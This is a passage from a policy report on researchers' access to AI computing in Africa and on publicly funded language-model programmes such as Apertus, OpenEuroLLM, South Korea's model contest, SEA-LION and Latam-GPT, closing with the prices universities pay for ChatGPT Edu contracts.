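Public machines are smaller and older. In *Take the Train*, Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) count up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries. Most of this capacity uses ordinary processors and does traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. South Africa's Lengau has 36 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design. Senegal's Taouey has 48 of them, and Côte d'Ivoire's machine has 24 chips of an even older type.

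Manouan and colleagues compare Lengau's one petaflop (a million billion operations a second) with the 72 to 144 petaflops of a single Nvidia server from 2024. This exaggerates the gap, because supercomputer ratings use much more precise arithmetic than AI needs. Memory is a fairer test. Lengau's V100 chips hold at most 32 gigabytes each, or 1,152 gigabytes in total. That is too little for Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, but enough for many copies of a model the size of Lisbon's Gervásio 70B.

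The University of Cape Town plans a modern computing cluster for researchers across Africa. The cluster is part of a £58 million programme funded by the British and Canadian governments and should open by early 2027, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300 by the end of the third.

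### What the access surveys measured

The broadest survey of research computing is *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers invited institutions, mainly through LinkedIn and the mailing lists of the Science for Africa Foundation in Nairobi, to describe their own computing. They received 118 submissions from 28 countries and kept 67. The average score was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3, which they report as 40.1% readiness. The scale measures how developed an institution's systems are, not the share of African scientists who have the computing they need. GPUs were among the weakest areas.

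The country scores need even more caution. Korir and colleagues pulled each one towards the continental average, which in its standard form works like this:

country score = (n × country's own average + 5 × continental average) ÷ (n + 5)

With 67 institutions spread over as many as 28 countries, the number that answered in a typical country (n) is two or three, so a country's own answers make up only about a third of its score. The published scores range from 34.6% to 49.9%, but this range is narrow partly because of the method, so it does not show that countries are nearly equal.

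A more famous figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which used records from 11,000 members of Zindi, a network that runs data-science competitions. About 1% had GPUs at work, and 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The other 95% used laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

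The figure describes people who chose to join a competition site, many of them students, so it is weak evidence about university laboratories. Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes installing subsidised chips in Africa. Others have also overstated the claim when repeating it. ITWeb Brainstorm calls it a survey, and the World Economic Forum applies it to "AI innovators" in general.

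Some of Tsado and Lee's prices look doubtful too. They estimate that $1,000 a month buys two hours a day on one Nvidia A100 chip, about $17 an hour, but that $5,000 buys five hours a day, about $33 an hour. Users of India's pool pay 72 cents an hour on average. The $33 rate is closer to the price of a server with eight such chips, so the 4% may be able to afford more computing than the article suggests.

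The World Economic Forum also reports 7 million GPU-hours of unmet demand for training models over three years. This is a small amount, since Cassava's 2,000 chips, running day and night, would supply it in about five months, and Sarvam AI's allocation in India was more than twice as large. Popa, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Cape Town centre is already full, so researchers have to compete for its chips with companies that can pay more.

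### Prices, payment cards and connections

Chips and cloud services cost about the same in dollars everywhere (AI4D, 2024), so they cost far more relative to African incomes. In *Bridging the new digital divide*, GSMA, the mobile operators' association, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenyan GDP per head is roughly $2,000, which implies a card costing about $1,500, the kind sold for gaming. An advanced chip at $40,000, the highest price GSMA quotes, would cost about 20 times Kenya's GDP per head.

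Users of hosted models don't have to buy hardware, but exchange rates still affect what they pay. A subscription at $240 a year equals about a tenth of GDP per head in Kenya and 0.3% in the United States. The same $20 monthly subscription cost a Nigerian about 9,200 naira in early 2023 and roughly 30,000 by the end of 2024. Paying can also be difficult. Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data from 2021 in which credit-card ownership averaged 4.2% in sub-Saharan Africa, and few cloud companies accept the mobile money that people use instead. Debit cards are more common and work with many services, so the credit-card figure probably makes paying look harder than it is.

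Korir and colleagues were surprised that institutions scored so poorly on connectivity, since about 38 national research networks already operate in Africa. They suspect the cause is inside the universities, in firewalls, old internal networks and rules for sharing bandwidth. A slow connection has little effect on chatting with a hosted model, but sending a terabyte of scans at 10 megabits per second would take nine days. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements showing a typical delay of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would not notice this delay, but it can disrupt live speech.

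Buying equipment is also slow. Korir and colleagues describe tenders and import procedures so long that grants expire and price quotations lapse. A laboratory can open a ChatGPT account in an afternoon, so poor infrastructure pushes researchers towards hosted models even if they would prefer to run their own.

### African models and what they build on

African teams have responded in several ways, with different sponsors and different kinds of reliance on foreign technology.

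| Effort | Who pays | Where the models run | What they build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane, a research network | Grants, including one from Google | Wherever a researcher tests them | Shared African data, used to test mostly foreign models |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, South Africa | Private investors | Users' own machines | Its own model, with computing rented abroad |
| N-ATLAS, Nigeria | Federal government, with the company Awarri | Users' own machines | Meta's Llama 3 |
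| Cassava's chip centres | Private investors | Cape Town, with four more countries planned | Nvidia chips and models |

Masakhane links researchers across the continent who collect data in African languages and publish it openly. In 2025, Google announced a $3 million grant to Masakhane's foundation. The network contributes to independence mainly by letting outsiders check what companies claim. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 datasets to test models in 64 African languages. The Decoder reported that an earlier test, IrokoBench, found an average performance gap of about 45% between English and the African languages it covered, and that closed models generally did better than open ones.

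The gap has narrowed for some languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted news by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. However, sorting news is an easy task. Results were weakest for low-resource languages such as Wolof, which is widely spoken in Senegal. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

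Other teams adapt foreign open-weight models. In Uganda, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) built two models on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and report in *Sunflower* that these understand most Ugandan languages better than any rival. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) similarly adapts models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Extra training does not always improve results. When *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as language tutors for English speakers, the AfriqueLLM versions scored below the original models. The researchers attribute this to AfriqueLLM's extra training, which was not meant for lessons in English.

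Adaptation works better for narrow tools. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) reports that an adapted open model for searching text by meaning performs competitively with Google's hosted model, so an archive of Hausa newspapers would lose little by using it instead.

Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch, mainly on five African languages, and released it in 2024. It has 0.4 billion parameters and fits on a laptop. Its developers reported that it beat many larger open models at judging whether a text is positive or negative, but a model of that size cannot help with a proof or a long program. Another South African company, Vambo AI, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 African languages in October 2026, according to Whitehead's *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*. Sarvam's largest model is 70 times the size of Vambo's. Although Lelapa trained its own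 model, it still relied on foreign suppliers. In a blog post, it complains that African start-ups rent overseas servers and have to work when it is night in Silicon Valley to get time on them.

### Nigeria's N-ATLAS

In September 2024 the Nigerian government partnered with Awarri, a Lagos start-up, to build a national language model, as TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) recounts. Awarri's documentation, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, describes an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, further trained on 392 million tokens in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Google Translate and OpenAI's models translated some of this text, and people then checked the translations. The national model therefore relies on the work of three American companies, although none of them can switch it off.

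Reviewers rated N-ATLAS's answers 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. The Hausa score is hard to trust because it is based on 140 ratings and combines 5.00 for usefulness with 1.11 for fairness. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) provides a better check by comparing N-ATLAS with Meta's standard Llama 3 on seven kinds of task from AfroBench, such as translation and school mathematics.

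| Average score (%) | Llama 3 8B | N-ATLAS | N-ATLAS, shown worked examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

Some of the improvement is probably not real. On reading questions with four possible answers, Llama scored 30.8% in English, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. With worked examples, it scored exactly 22.9% in each of the three Nigerian languages, as if it had chosen the same option for every question. The test setup may have misread its replies. The reading questions account for about five of the eight points that N-ATLAS gained in English, but fewer than two of the 14 it gained in Yoruba, so the gains in Nigerian languages are more believable. The comparison includes no hosted model, so it does not show whether N-ATLAS handles Hausa better than Gemini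 does.

The *N-ATLAS* page of NCAIR, Nigeria's national AI centre, calls the model open source, but the licence covers only organisations with up to 1,000 active users a month. Larger ones need a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry, so a big Nigerian university could not offer the national model to all its students on the free terms. Use is small in any case. In August 2026 the model's page showed 259 downloads in the past month, while the download page for Masakhane's *AfroBench* lists about 1,040 for one of its question sets.

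In July 2026, Nigeria joined Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Togo in ATLAS Umoja AI to share data and expertise on African languages. Zindi and Awarri are also members. The announcement by GSMA (2026) does not include a budget.

### Cassava's chip centres

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, aims to install up to 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. Manouan and colleagues put the cost at about $720 million. Popa reports that, with the Cape Town centre full, Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly for Nvidia chips. $1 billion would buy at most 25,000 chips at $40,000 each. Chislett says that 40,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, so 25,000 would need over 60.

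In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) objects mainly that private power deals could give the chip centres reliable electricity inside public grids that fail everyone else. Awonusi nevertheless accepts that African researchers cannot take a meaningful part in AI if they must rent all their computing abroad.

It is unclear how many researchers Cassava serves. IT-Online quotes Masiyiwa as saying that most of the continent's universities already have access to its computing. His claim is hard to reconcile with the weak GPU scores in the survey by Korir and colleagues, unless "access" means only that a university could buy time. Cassava made a more definite commitment in November 2025, when it agreed to provide computing to charities that the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) supports in eight countries, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda.

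Cassava also sells access to models, including some from third parties, through an online exchange. In October 2026 it announced it was adding Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, which run on Cassava's own chips, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. A university that buys through the exchange should ask where each model runs, because an American order against hosted models would cut off a third-party model that Cassava only passes requests to, while Nemotron in Cape Town would keep working.

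### The African Union's strategy and funding plans

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in July 2024. The Union asked member states to write national strategies and invest in data, skills and computing, but it cannot make them pay. By September 2025 about 30% of members had published or drafted a strategy, according to Manouan and colleagues, and more than 20 others were working on one. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, governments proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources, about 80 times the cost of Cassava's planned network. The $60 billion was a fundraising target, and no government was bound to contribute.

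Countries that share computing also need common rules on data. The African Union's data policy framework encourages countries to let data cross borders, but several members require organisations to store some data at home. Those requirements might prevent a health study in two countries from combining its patient records on a machine in Cape Town. Agreement has been slow, and the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, did not get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023.

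### What foreign providers offer and what happens to the data

Free access often comes through companies or charities instead of governments. Stanford FSI notes that philanthropic organisations now broker agreements between American AI companies and poorer countries for particular uses. It doubts that these deals can grow into a system. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Rwanda in February 2026 that covers health, education and the public sector. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would bring Microsoft's cloud to East Africa.

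Announcements like these usually describe licences, training and investment, but not the clauses on data. By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train models on what customers send through paid business services, though they may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user changes a setting. A Kenyan scientist whose university has no contract may therefore give a company more data than a Californian colleague whose university has one.

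Several cases involving Chinese technology suggest that an African institution should care at least as much about where a model runs as about which country it comes from. Sunbird AI, which made the Sunflower models, uses a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen, so it need not send Alibaba any data. In 2018 Zimbabwe made a deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk for facial-recognition systems, and press reports said that CloudWalk would receive images of Zimbabweans to improve its accuracy on darker skin. The same year the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years, which both China and the Union denied.

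### Whether access repeats older forms of extraction

Critics of the AI trade in Africa compare it to colonial trade, as Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan did for India. African speakers supply text and recordings, and African workers label data for low pay. In Kenya, workers for an OpenAI contractor earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text. Stanford FSI found that fear of extraction and dependence, more than fear of catastrophic accidents, drives the demand for AI sovereignty in many emerging economies.

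Extraction can also happen within a country. Volunteers across Nigeria contributed language data to N-ATLAS, and Awarri, a party to the model's commercial licences, can now earn money from it. The volunteers may be content with that because anyone can download the model for free, but local ownership does not by itself give them a share of the income.

Defenders of foreign access argue that researchers have few good alternatives. Closed models have usually done better than open ones in African languages, the locally trained models are tiny, and few universities can run a large open-weight model. A university that refused ChatGPT on principle would deprive its scientists of a useful tool and barely affect OpenAI. This is a strong argument against giving up hosted models, but it does not answer complaints about the terms of access, since a provider could offer the same access without training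 on users' data and could pay for the recordings it needs.

How far African institutions can improve those terms depends on what they can withhold. Companies can find plenty of English text elsewhere, but good recordings in a language like Wolof are scarce, so the people who hold them have bargaining power, especially if several countries negotiate together. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use this power only once, because companies will then look for other sources. A university that publishes its recordings freely, as Masakhane's members do, gives up that power in exchange for better models and independent tests in its own languages.

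The risk from a sudden withdrawal also depends on the work. A linguist who studies Wolof would lose little, because hosted models handle Wolof poorly. An epidemiologist in Accra who writes code with Claude in English would lose as much as a colleague in Paris and would have more trouble replacing it. An open-weight model running on Cassava's chips would be the obvious substitute, but the Cape Town centre had no room for new users in November 2026.

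## Public models in Europe, East Asia and Latin America

Switzerland and South Korea have far more money and computing power than most African countries, but their governments also worry about depending on foreign-hosted models. Both have funded models that their own teams trained from scratch. Twenty European organisations are jointly trying to do the same, while Singapore and a group of Latin American institutions led from Chile have mostly adapted foreign open-weight models.

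### Apertus in Switzerland

The Swiss AI Initiative brings together two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. In September 2025 it released the Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the larger model on 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The models' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant of time on that machine. The initiative, which also funds other research, began with about 10 million GPU-hours and 20 million Swiss francs.

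Most developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. The Swiss team also published its training data, code and methods. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the team removed personal information from the data and respected website owners' opt-outs. Researchers can therefore search the training text to see whether it contains the questions in a test, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT.

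CSCS announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and promised regular updates (CSCS, 2026). The developers trained the existing models further instead of starting again. Public AI, which runs Apertus for users abroad, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that they trained the larger model on another two trillion tokens and the smaller one on another four trillion. The new version also accepts images and works through problems step by step before answering.

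Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year but has weaknesses on key tasks that limit how well it competes. The download count overstates the number of users because some programs download a new copy each time they start. Still, a department can easily try Apertus, since the larger model takes up 70 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, half the memory of one H200 chip.

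### OpenEuroLLM and Europe's shared supercomputers

OpenEuroLLM is a €37.4 million project to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 partners, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, helps lead it.

OpenEuroLLM has no supercomputer of its own, so it applies for time on those of EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and European governments buy and share supercomputers. In December 2025 the project announced that it had won more than 10 million GPU-hours on four of these machines, in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is a little over half the GPU-hours India gave to Sarvam alone, and some of the European chips are older.

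The first model, Prelude 9B, came out on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. The team closely copied the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 but trained its own weights, so Alibaba has no control over the model. About 80% of the training data is in English, and the rest covers 35 other languages.

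Scientists cannot yet do much with Prelude because it is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, warns readers not to expect a European chat assistant and reports that a dialogue version should follow within weeks. The consortium has published nearly everything else under the Apache licence, including copies of the model from different stages of training, but is still preparing the data from the final stage for release.

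EuroHPC also serves teams outside the consortium. The Latvian company Tilde trained its 30-billion-parameter model TildeOpen on LUMI, the Finnish machine. A smaller European partnership built the model described in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which performs about as well as other models of its size on multilingual tests. Its developers have since won two million GPU-hours on Jupiter, the German machine, to add speech, images and video.

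### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry makes companies compete for its support. It chose five teams in 2025, lends them chips and drops the weakest after each round. The original aim was a Korean model that performed about 95% as well as the world's best.

The ministry also requires the models to be Korean in origin. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, after finding that Naver's model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The games company NC AI also left, and the start-up Motif Technologies took one of the vacant places.

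In August the ministry evaluated four teams and eliminated Motif. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the average and best scores for each part of the evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Tests by a state agency, NIA | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
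| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG AI Research |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG AI Research |

Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. If the ministry converted index scores to points in proportion, as Motif's 11.9 out of 25 suggests, the three teams that survived the cut averaged only about 35. In *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, Lee (2026) reports that the ministry marked Motif down for usability. Scores in most other categories were close, so small differences in opinion about usefulness outweighed a large difference in ability.

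There is a case for the government's decision to stop supporting Motif's model. Motif is a small research company, while SK Telecom already runs its model in large commercial services and Upstage is putting its own into the web portal Daum. But a mathematician who needs the strongest available Korean model would want Motif's. In a November speech, Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, gave scores of 63 for the best American model, 60 for the best Chinese one and 47 for Korea (안, 2026, *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*). The Korean figure matches Motif's score.

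The remaining teams are getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) puts the rental cost at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. That is about $6.80 per chip-hour if each team has 1,000 chips, as the price implies. The average bid in India was about $1.28 per chip-hour, but mostly for older, slower chips.

SK Telecom's first contest model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, and anyone may use, change and resell it. The company rented or bought the chips itself for the main training run, which took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. That is at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, a sixth of Sarvam's allocation. A.X K1's successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and would fit on one server of eight H200s at eight bits per parameter. A large university could afford one such server, whereas Kimi K3 needs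 three.

The programme's future is uncertain. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027, and in March it plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme to build frontier models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes the Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob, who doubts that both are needed because companies and public bodies would probably use the stronger model. Eom promised that support for the existing contest would continue after the third round.

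### Adapted models in Singapore and Latin America

AI Singapore, a national research programme, launched the SEA-LION language models for Southeast Asian languages in late 2023, when the government announced a S$70 million language-model programme. It trained the first versions, which were small, from scratch. It then switched to adapting foreign open-weight models, using Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in turn. It has trained the models on chips belonging to the Singaporean telephone company Singtel and on Amazon's cloud.

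AI Singapore is a rare example of a public programme that can easily switch to a different base model. If Alibaba stops publishing weights, AI Singapore can still apply its own regional text and tests to another company's model. The Qwen-based version, from November 2025, ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on the programme's own test of Southeast Asian languages. That test may favour AI Singapore's model, but the ranking also includes rivals it did not build. A compressed copy of the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

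The Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo trained SEA-LION models further to make Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesian and several regional languages. Sahabat-AI is therefore built on an American company's weights that a Singaporean agency had adapted, and each developer holds its own copy.

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with dozens of institutions across the region. Its reported budget was about $550,000, largely from the development bank CAF, which is under 2% of OpenEuroLLM's budget. CENIA could build the model so cheaply because it started from Llama and trained it further on Latin American text. It used Amazon's cloud for the first version and planned to move later ones to a new supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

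Linna (2026) reports in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* that the model is meant to correct linguistic bias and cultural gaps in existing models. Few independent tests have checked whether it does. The most useful test would ask Latam-GPT and the plain Llama model the same questions about, say, Peruvian law or Mapuche history. The Nigerian comparison used a similar approach with N-ATLAS.

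Both programmes rely on foreign companies to keep publishing the weights of strong models, which Meta and Alibaba no longer always do. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* suggests that builders may turn instead to Gemma, Mistral or training from scratch. Latam-GPT is more exposed than SEA-LION because CENIA has worked with only one family of models. Moving to another base model would mean repeating the training, but the cost of half a million dollars is manageable.

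### What makes researchers use a public model

The best evidence of use comes from Switzerland, and most of it concerns jobs that foreign-hosted models do badly or that institutions are not allowed to send abroad. The canton of Ticino trained Apertus further to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* describes a similar gain in translation into Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Lia Rumantscha, the Romansh language organisation, says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

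Apertus is also useful to scientists who study AI itself. In June 2026 its developers released 16 small versions to demonstrate ways of shrinking a model. Researchers can compare each one with the original model and its training text, which they can't do with a hosted model. Prelude's intermediate copies should be useful to the same researchers, even before the chat version is released.

For general help, foreign services are usually preferred to public models. The Swiss web agency Liip runs two versions of ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot about the city of Zurich, and put the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 into the open-source version a day after its release. But for the main service it replaced an OpenAI model with a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. The agency knew both options well and had good reason to promote the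 Swiss one.

South Korea shows a similar pattern. About 91% of Koreans who used an AI app in October used ChatGPT, according to Eom's speech, and the number using Claude had risen from 140,000 to 2.1 million in a year. These figures cover consumers rather than scientists, but Korean laboratories can choose from the same services, and a model that scores 47 when its rivals score 63 will struggle to attract users who have that choice.

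Ease of use also matters. A scientist can open Apertus in a web page without logging in, and companies can run it through Swisscom, the national telephone company. Using Prelude requires someone who can load a base model and train it further. Public projects also lack the conversations from which commercial providers learn what users want. The Apertus team has begun to fill that gap through Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and an AI assistant and will pass on feedback its users volunteer.

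This evidence does not show how many scientists use public models. Download counts include companies and hobbyists as well as laboratories, and Ticino's translators are civil servants. Still, the pattern suggests that a ministry will get more use from a model for a task its researchers cannot do elsewhere than from a national chatbot.

### Whether small countries gain by pooling

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers pool capability regionally, because few can pay for frontier training on their own. They think such countries can control the running of a model, as well as data and governance. Evidence from the five programmes supports pooling more strongly for some parts of the work than for others.

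Sharing supercomputers has clearly helped. Latvia has under two million people and could not have bought a supercomputer like LUMI, yet a Latvian company trained a 30-billion-parameter model on it. Pooling text also makes sense, since Spanish speakers in twenty countries share most of what a language model needs to learn. OpenEuroLLM copies its datasets to several EuroHPC machines, which saves each team from collecting and storing them again.

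The case for building one model together is weaker. The Swiss AI Initiative took 21 months from its launch to produce a 70-billion-parameter conversational model, while the multinational OpenEuroLLM project took 22 months to produce a 9-billion-parameter model that cannot hold a conversation. Switzerland did better alone despite its size, but it is rich and has two leading technical universities and more than 10,000 advanced chips in its Alps supercomputer, so its example offers little to Latvia or Uruguay.

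Critics say that joint projects move slowly, and OpenEuroLLM is some evidence for this. In March 2026 it planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer, but Prelude did not come out until December. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the coordinator, Jan Hajič, had already named the main difficulty as "securing more compute for creating the final models". The project received its large grant of computing time ten months after it began. Much of the delay may therefore come from waiting for computing time, and a small country working alone without its own supercomputer would also have to wait.

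EuroLLM is the better comparison because it is also a joint European project and used the same shared computers. Its smaller group of partners released a 9-billion-parameter model in December 2024, two years before Prelude, and a 22-billion-parameter one by early 2026. Working across borders did not prevent these releases. OpenEuroLLM's consortium of 20 may have too many people to consult, although it also spent its first year on datasets and test models that other teams can use.

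Korea's SK Telecom finished A.X K1 in about four months because it already had engineers, chips and earlier models. A ministry with no such company to support cannot match that schedule by holding a contest. For most small research systems, sharing computers and text while letting small teams build the models seems the better choice, though five programmes with such different budgets are too little evidence to be sure.

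### Counting projects and comparing control

The most complete list of such programmes is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS published in April 2026 and updated in August. The August version lists 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS does not score countries, though governments sometimes cite the index as a ranking. The closest thing to a national result is the number of projects listed for each country.

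The method paper for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three conditions for including a project. A government must back it with both a formal document and money or other resources. The project must aim to protect a national interest in security, the economy or culture, and it must build computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for computing or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS also grades each entry internally on the quality of its evidence and how well it meets the conditions, and leaves out the weakest.

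India has the most projects in the CNAS index, with 11, but this does not mean it is ahead of Korea in models, because a government can get five entries by splitting one programme into five. The index leaves out the United States and China, private ventures without government backing, and contracts that only buy access to a commercial model. It counts announced projects alongside working ones, and its investment totals combine promises with money already spent. It also does not measure use, which is what a research ministry most needs to know.

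The CNAS index dates each project by its announcement, so it lists a Qwen-based project in Singapore in 2023, although SEA-LION's Qwen version came out in 2025. The use of Chinese base models therefore grew even more suddenly than the index shows.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three-fifths of sovereign AI projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the computing projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose building on a foreign model, 14 used Llama. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but some governments may have stopped naming their suppliers.

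The table below shows who could withdraw or refuse each ingredient in eight cases. "Domestic" means that organisations in the country decide. "Shared" means that partners in several countries decide, or that local and foreign organisations each supply a part. The two African cases are Lelapa AI's InkubaLM and Cassava's service running Nvidia's Nemotron models. The weights row shows who trained the model, and the operation row shows who can run the finished model.

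| | Apertus (Switzerland) | OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Contest models (South Korea) | SEA-LION (Singapore) | Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | Sarvam (India) | InkubaLM (South Africa) | Cassava's Nemotron service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| Computing | Domestic | Shared | Domestic | Shared | Foreign | Domestic | Foreign | Shared |
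| Training data | Domestic | Shared | Domestic | Shared | Shared | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign |
| Weights | Domestic | Shared | Domestic | Shared | Shared | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign |
| Day-to-day operation | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Shared |
| Money | Domestic | Shared | Domestic | Domestic | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Sarvam's funding counts as shared because American venture funds have invested alongside the Indian state. Korea comes closest to changing the first row, since Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI and SK Telecom with another, Rebellions. The chip designers would still have to show that their chips can train large models, as all the contest's known training runs have used Nvidia hardware.

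## What contracts and negotiations show about bargaining power

Countries that train their own models still buy American chips, and most of their scientists use American-hosted models. The terms these countries can insist on depend on their alternatives to the seller. University contracts with OpenAI show this most clearly, although few universities publish what they pay.

### What universities pay for ChatGPT

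California State University signed its first contract with OpenAI in early 2025 without inviting other bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). It paid $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu for its 523,000 students and staff:

$17,000,000 ÷ (18 months × 523,000 people) = $1.81 per person per month

The university got a discount of about 90% on the individual subscription price of $20 a month. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year (Local News Matters, 2026). The contract now covers about 533,000 people at $2.03 each per month, a 13% increase in the price per person.

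The switching-cost model predicts a low first price and a higher second one, but a 13% rise is weak evidence for it. Inflation explains part of the increase, and use also grew. The Orion's *Chatting it up with high priced bots* put the number of activated accounts at more than 140,000 in September 2025. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students, roughly 250,000 people, had activated one a year later. The monthly price per activated account therefore fell from $6.75 to $4.32. Some of those accounts are probably idle, but OpenAI may well earn less per question than it did at the start.

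The price rise is also weak evidence of how locked in the university is. If a rival had offered the old price, a switching cost of only $8 per person would have let OpenAI charge the new one for three years. Cal State had some reason to bargain hard but still ended up paying more. It faced budget cuts, and *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewal.

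When the University of California, Davis, renewed its ChatGPT Edu agreement, the annual price for each member of staff fell by 40%, from $240 to $144, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. The new contract also set an allowance of 100 credits a week for the advanced models and the coding tool, while leaving use of the basic models unlimited. A historian who drafts letters with a basic model saves money, but a physicist whose coding agent runs all week may get less service for the lower price. Farrell and Klemperer warned that a contract can fix the price and still leave the seller free to reduce quality.

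Competition probably helped Davis, which also offers its staff Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Its licences lapse each year unless the user asks for a new one, so the university stops paying for people who no longer use the service. Cal State pays for everyone, including the half who have never signed in. That explains much of the gap between its $2.03 a month and the $12 that Davis pays, but even per activated account Davis pays almost three times as much, so larger buyers seem to get a large discount.

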